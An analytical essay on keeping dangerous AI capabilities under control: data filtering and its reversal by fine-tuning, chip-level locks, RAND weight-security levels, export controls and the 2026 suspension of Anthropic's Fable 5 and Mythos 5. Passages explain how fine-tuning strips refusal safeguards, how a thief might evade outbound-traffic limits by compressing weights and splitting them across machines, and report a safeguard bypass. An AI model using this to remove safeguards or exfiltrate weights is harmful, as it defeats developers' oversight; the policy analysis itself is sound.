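A developer that expects its weights to spread can try to make sure they contain less that is dangerous. The usual method is to train a finished model to refuse certain requests. The model still contains the knowledge, and the refusals are a comparatively shallow change on top of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that people can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of text.)

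"Unlearning" is meant to go further by erasing the knowledge from a finished model, but it has mostly had the same weakness. Fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back quickly, which suggests that the method hid it rather than removed it.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed the knowledge from the model's training data. An attacker then has to teach it to the model from the start and needs suitable text to do so.

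They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text. For others, they first searched the text for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training set contained enough of these terms to be flagged, and the strictest filter removed them all. A gentler version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

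They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

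On that second version the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly weakened the other safeguards. Ordinary businesses may therefore remove those safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

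The protection failed when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer along with the question. The filtered models used the passage about as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model.

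Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic language have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training text, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any part of it.

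### How much retraining it takes

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the text used to train these models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the obstacle. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good the data would need to be. The data is also a digital good, so if someone assembled and shared it, the next attacker would pay only for the computing.

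Later researchers have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, which removed medical knowledge with less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest model did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model needed only about 30 times less computing.

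That factor measures how little medicine the model learned, not how long it would resist an attacker. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model match an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, suppression tripled that amount for a model with about 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 for one with about a billion.

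The larger model needed about 2.1 million tokens, perhaps twenty books' worth, instead of 100,000. When the researchers stopped a longer attack, it was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model. These figures can't be compared directly with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured performance on exam questions rather than the ability to predict text, but a well-funded laboratory could easily handle either amount of text.

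The least encouraging result comes from specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but almost unaffected elsewhere, and this gap widened as the models grew. But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

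Restoring the largest model took a larger share of its original training than restoring the smaller ones did, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite pattern or none in language models. The training required might therefore become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested that. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so an attacker would have little trouble finding it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

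Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove before publishing the weights. The developer could then offer the complete model to trusted users through hosted access. Researchers have tried this separation on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

All these methods cause some delay and require an attacker to have data, skill and a little money. They stop people who would only download a model and ask it questions, but they do less to stop people who download a version that someone else has already retrained.

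### Chips that refuse to run a file

A rule built into a chip has an advantage over one built into a file because nobody can download another chip. Some of the parts needed to build in such a rule already exist, though mostly for other purposes.

| Function | What exists | What people have proposed for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running only approved software | Phones and game consoles check programs; many AI chips check their own built-in software | Checking the model as well |
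| Reporting what the chip is running | Attestation in confidential computing | Reports to regulators or foreign inspectors |
| Slowing one kind of work | Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining | Limits on very large training runs |
| Reporting location | Optional monitoring software from Nvidia | A legal requirement for exported chips |
| Stopping when a licence expires | Ordinary software subscriptions | Operating licences that a regulator could refuse to renew |

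Nvidia's mining limit is the closest precedent. In February 2021 the company began selling a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, it accidentally released a driver (the software that operates the card) that removed the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that bypassed the limit completely.

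Recognising a forbidden AI model would be harder than recognising cryptocurrency mining, because most models make a chip do much the same arithmetic whether they are writing poetry or malicious code. A list of banned files would miss any copy that someone had altered slightly. The chip could accept only files with an approved signature, as a game console does, but then every student and company would need permission to run a model of their own. Few buyers would want such a chip if they could get one without the restriction.

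Operating licences would avoid this problem by restricting who can use a chip rather than which files it can run. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, suggested in 2024 that exported AI chips could require a licence that has to be renewed regularly. A regulator could withhold the licence from a smuggler or a sanctioned company. The chip would not need to recognise any particular model, but its licensing system would have to resist tampering by an owner with tools and plenty of time.

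Foreign customers may also reject chips that another government can switch off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A real shutdown mechanism would give buyers a reason to prefer a Chinese chip and would give hackers something to attack.

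### What the attacker gains

Copy protection such as Denuvo for games and CSS for films has often held for a while against hobbyists. A player who pirates a game saves perhaps $70. Crackers also work for reputation, but few have a laboratory or are paid for the work.

A state might gain far more from breaking the lock on a model. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, and training a comparable model would cost $500 million. An attempt is then worth $50 million on average, so it makes sense to try, and to try again after a failure. It is worth less if the state can download a nearly equal model for free or expects to build its own within months.

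A hardware lock that lasts a year may be useful to a company that wants to stay ahead of competitors, but it is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous ability in the weights.

The proposals also differ in how many chip makers have to take part. An encrypted model needs only one maker, since the file stays locked on other makers' chips. Fingerprints and data filtering need none. But a rule that chips must refuse unapproved models works only if every maker of suitable chips adopts it, because an ordinary copy of the weights will run on any chip without the rule. Even then, the rule would not cover the millions of capable graphics cards people already own.

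## How well does control at the developer work, and for how long?

While a developer keeps a model's weights private, nobody has to find, trace or lock copies. Control can still fail if somebody steals the weights or another developer publishes a model that does the same work.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They grouped attackers by their skill, money and time, and defined five corresponding security levels (SL1 to SL5). A company at a given level can probably stop the matching class of attackers and any weaker ones.

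| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
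| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes research that identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. One of the researchers runs Irregular, a security company. The methods include bribing an employee and tampering with equipment before it is delivered. A thief needs only one method to work, so a company that spends heavily on network security gains little if a technician can walk out with a disk.

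Nevo and colleagues recommended moving all copies of the weights onto a few closely guarded systems and letting fewer people access them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

The highest level, SL5, would need some things that take years to develop, such as completely isolated networks and hardware that holds the weights but lets only answers out. The first version of a detailed standard for such data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. It defines SL5 only as the level at which a company "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation by the world's most capable attackers.

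### Nine days to steal a terabyte

Model weights are far larger than most secrets, which helps the developer protect them from theft. A spy can photograph a page of plans in a second, but must move hundreds of gigabytes to steal a large model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its report on them lists limits on outbound network traffic among the security measures. In the announcement, excerpted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it wanted to set these limits low enough to probably detect a thief before the whole model file had left, even if the thief had already broken into much of the company's network.

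At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes 800,000 seconds to send, or about nine days. That gives the security team a good chance of noticing, but a thief who first compresses the weights from 16 bits each to 4 needs only a little over two days.

A popular service also has to send a lot of data to its users. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so 100 million answers a day come to 600 gigabytes, or about 56 megabits per second. The company therefore could not limit its total traffic to 10 megabits per second. A thief might hide the weights among the answers. The company could instead limit each machine. If 1,000 machines share the work equally, each sends about 56 kilobits per second on average. With a limit of 100 kilobits per second, a thief who controls one machine needs about two and a half years to send a terabyte, but only 22 hours if they control all 1,000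 and send a different piece from each.

The limit therefore has to be combined with monitoring that can spot unusual traffic across many machines. The developer also needs some fast connections to copy new models to the data centres that serve customers, and those connections need separate guards. These measures don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### When the thief works there

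An employee with permission to copy the weights does not have to break in. Anthropic's report also listed two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions.

Theft can become much less likely if it takes two employees instead of one. Suppose 100 employees can reach the weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance in a given year of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 9.5%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.5%, and those two would still have to find each other.

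Requiring a second person to approve each request won't stop a lone thief if colleagues routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. A foreign agency might also recruit two people, in which case their decisions would not be independent.

### Which level have developers reached?

Developers do not publicly state their RAND level, according to the speaker in *Security*. They have good reasons to be vague, since a precise account of their weaknesses would help a thief, but their vagueness leaves outsiders with little to check.

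Anthropic says its ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, or state attacks that use new methods, so by Anthropic's own description it was not designed to resist a determined intelligence agency. This level of protection is closest to RAND's SL3.

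Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even this standard, because other companies own many of the data centres that run its models, and those companies' employees have physical access to the machines. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the standard covered such employees. The staff member had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Neither side can settle the matter in public without an independent inspection.

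A company can also lose its lead if rivals learn its methods, even if its weights never leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, which are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. An employee can pass some of this knowledge on in a short conversation, which limits on outbound traffic can't prevent. A rival who learns the method still has to pay for training, but can then build a similar model without the original weights.

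### A licence for weights above 10²⁶ operations

The United States briefly had a law aimed at the developer. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its list of controlled items as entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. A leading data-centre chip of the time could perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would have needed just over three months to reach that threshold.

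*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified its strict approach with reasoning similar to that of Biddle and colleagues. If somebody diverted a set of weights "even once", it would be difficult to stop them spreading around the world. A company would need a licence to send controlled weights anywhere abroad, and BIS would normally refuse. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt if they met security conditions. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

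The control exempted published weights. Officials knew of no open-weight model that had crossed the threshold, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. People could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the control if they added only limited training.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal a model when they could download a better one. As National Law Review notes, the threshold would therefore rise as developers published stronger models. If the best open model performed as well as a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer cover any closed model trained with fewer operations. Officials had refused to let foreign availability bind them in this way over encryption, but they wrote a version of that constraint into this control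 entry.

Each model would have stayed under control only until an open model caught up. Officials described the aim as a staged spread of AI, in which people would have time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights were widely available. They did not restrict hosted access, so foreign customers could keep sending questions to the most advanced American models as long as the weights stayed where they were.

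Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it two days before the main deadline of 15 May 2025, saying that it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, instead describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the rule provides no evidence about whether licensing stops weights from leaking.

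### If a thief posts the weights

It is unclear whether the exemption for published weights would cover a controlled model that a thief put on a public website.

The wording of the published exclusion gives some support to treating a stolen file as published once it is posted publicly. The exclusion depends on whether the public can obtain the file without restrictions on passing it further, and it does not expressly require the owner's consent. The reasoning behind 4E091 also supports this reading. BIS exempted weaker closed models because better ones were already available to everyone, and a stolen file on a torrent is just as available as one the developer posted.

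One argument that export controls still apply to stolen model weights after they leak is that the owner has not lifted any restrictions. The developer may still claim trade-secret protection or copyright, and can demand that websites take the file down. Regulators would also dislike a reading of the rules that let a thief end an export control by violating it. Even if later copies were free of control, the thief might have broken the law by sending the weights abroad.

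Whether a stolen model counted as published would also have mattered to other companies, because 4E091 compared closed models with the most advanced published one. If it counted, the stolen model could have become the new benchmark, and one theft would have released every weaker closed model from the control. If it did not, American companies would have needed a licence to send abroad a file that foreigners could already download. The second result is odder in practice, but it would have prevented a theft from loosening the control on other models.

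### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict hosted access. Anthropic had just launched two models, Fable 5 for the general public and the more capable Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

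At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreigners anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Kahn (2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

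In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that broadly unlocked dangerous abilities, though the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would nearly stop public releases of new models.

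That account comes from a company defending its product, and the government did not publish its evidence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

On 26 June the department sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model for ordinary customers, remained switched off.

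The department lifted both controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The order had lasted eighteen days, and the company began restoring access on 1 July.

### Is an answer an export?

The department had used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials fairly regularly send such letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

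Lawyers' main objection was that Anthropic had not exported anything. Its users send questions and receive answers, and the weights stay with the company. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

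Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the deemed-export rule, which the department needed to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule applies only when there is a release, and BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule also exempts object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that Fable's answers are a release because people can train a rival model on them. But if laborious copying of that kind doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make providing answers one.

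The legal grounds also fitted the order badly. One was a power to stop items reaching military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer. The other, a broader power, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but it still doesn't specify that answering a question is an export.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the published exclusion. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had made the service widely available but the public never had the weights.

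Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software and had staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "existential" harm to its business, argued that the department had exceeded its powers, and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, but the announcements did not link that decision to the lawsuit.

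Some critics accepted that the government needs this kind of power but wanted rules for it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". Anthropic likewise said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### What the shutdown tested

Anthropic's compliance shows that a developer can withdraw hosted access within hours, from hundreds of millions of people and in every country at once. Nobody outside Anthropic could keep running Fable 5, however skilled or determined they were, and users kept only the answers they had already received. Microsoft also acted within hours when it tried to recall WizardLM-2, but people who had downloaded that model kept it.

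The shutdown was also easy to reverse, unlike the publication of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo. If the government was wrong, its mistake deprived customers of access for less than three weeks.

Officials meant the order to exclude foreigners, but it also excluded Americans because the company had no quick way to tell the two apart. A hosted service could collect proof of nationality in advance, but this would burden honest users, and spies could still borrow an American's account.

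Some people compared the order to the government's pursuit of PGP, which is reasonable as a complaint about officials stretching export law to cover new software but misleading about enforcement. By the time Customs began investigating Zimmermann, copies of PGP were on computers all over the world, beyond the government's control. In 2026 the government sent one letter to one company, Anthropic, which still held the weights. The 2026 case doesn't show what officials could have done if Anthropic had published them.

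### How far behind are open models?

Keeping a model closed delays other people's access to its abilities until somebody publishes an equivalent. Researchers measure that delay by counting the months until an open-weight model matches the closed model's score on a set of tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability and predate the models of 2026, so they are only a rough guide to how long a particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks, remains available only in closed models.

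News from 2026 also suggests a gap of months rather than years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, wrote that they could get within a few months of the American frontier by training on American models' answers.

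The average lag between closed and open models can mislead. Open models may match closed ones on popular tests that developers aim for, but trail on long and unusual tasks. Counting from a closed model's public launch also leaves out the time its developer had it internally, so the developer's head start is longer than the measured lag.

The length of the gap also depends partly on what the leading open developers choose to publish. It would grow if they stopped publishing their best models, and disappear if one of them published a model ahead of everyone else's.

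### The July letter

Kimi K3's success started a debate about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. According to PPC Land, reports emerged in mid-July that parts of the Trump administration were considering limits on Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories within three days and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

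Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let universities and small companies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because people who defend computer networks need models as good as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail too, and that a breach at one company matters much more if only a few companies hold all the advanced AI.

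Anthropic did not sign. In a reply it published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because the people he worries about probably don't run legitimate American businesses. A hostile government could also train a dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

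Amodei agreed that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. He proposed three measures, all of which would apply before that point:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter companies from copying models by training on their answers on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

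The third measure would work only if China took part, as Amodei acknowledged. He thought China might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

Fortune (2026) read the reply as subtly undermining the letter, in part because Amodei said he was more concerned about chip exports, copying and safety testing. In August, David Sacks, a prominent critic of mandatory testing, compared the testing agency Amodei wanted to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences (Fortune, 2026). He predicted long waits and said China would not accept the same constraints.

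Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Anthropic sells hosted access and would gain if open competitors had to wait. These interests don't make any of their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the points each side concedes. The companies that want to publish weights and the company that keeps its weights private agree that control ends at release.

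### Does denial speed up the rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot stop advanced AI from spreading by denying it to others. They write that after three years of American limits on chip exports, Chinese models were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

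They think the controls may have caused some of this by pushing Chinese companies to build their own cheaper technology and give it away. The June order would have a similar effect on customers. A foreign bank that has seen an American model become unavailable overnight has a reason to choose one it can download and keep. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Encryption firms abroad had similarly used the American rules in their advertising.

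The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing of its release and its marketing. The OpenRouter figures measure what price-conscious programmers use, which is weak evidence of which models are most capable. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy all the American chips they wanted. Amodei believes they would be better, and that the chip limits are the main reason China has not overtaken the United States.

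Graylin and Rosenwasser are more persuasive about the drawbacks of control. They cite estimates that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Not all of those people are foreign nationals under export law, but an order like the one in June can still lock a company's own engineers out of the model they are building. They also dispute the claim that China will not regulate. Chinese developers must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. These assessments show that China's government can make developers ask permission before a launch, but not that it tests models for help with weapons, since they deal partly with political content.

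### What defenders can do with a few months

If control at the developer buys only a few months for each model, its value depends on what people do in that time.

Defenders of computer systems could fix many flaws if they get a new model before attackers do. Suppose the model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives defenders access first. If they repair half of the remaining flaws each month, 1,250 are left after three months and about 39 after eight. An attacker who then gets an equally good open model has far fewer flaws to exploit, though one in the right place can be enough, and some old equipment never gets repaired.

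Under the exemption of 26 June, organisations that defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. On the same day another developer, which Graylin and Rosenwasser identify as OpenAI, gave its new model first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A developer can stage a launch like this only while it holds the weights, because it cannot expect a file released only to defenders to stay with them.

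The delay helps little if nobody uses the time. During the eighteen-day order, most defenders lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The signatories of the July letter have a fair point, because small companies and public bodies are rarely on a list of trusted partners, and an open model may be the first powerful one they can use.

Defences against biological weapons are much less likely to catch up in a few months. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach everyone. A delay of three to eight months would end long before those defences were ready. It helps mainly by giving governments time to test the first closed model with this ability, warn other developers and try to persuade them to leave the knowledge out of the models they publish.

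The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded from the July dispute that restricting access would not keep advanced AI from sophisticated actors, and that institutions have to prepare for powerful tools to be widely available. Those preparations take time, which for now comes mainly from developers keeping their weights closed. Each new closed model gives defenders another period to prepare, but it also brings new abilities to prepare for, so they fall behind if the next open model arrives before they finish their repairs.
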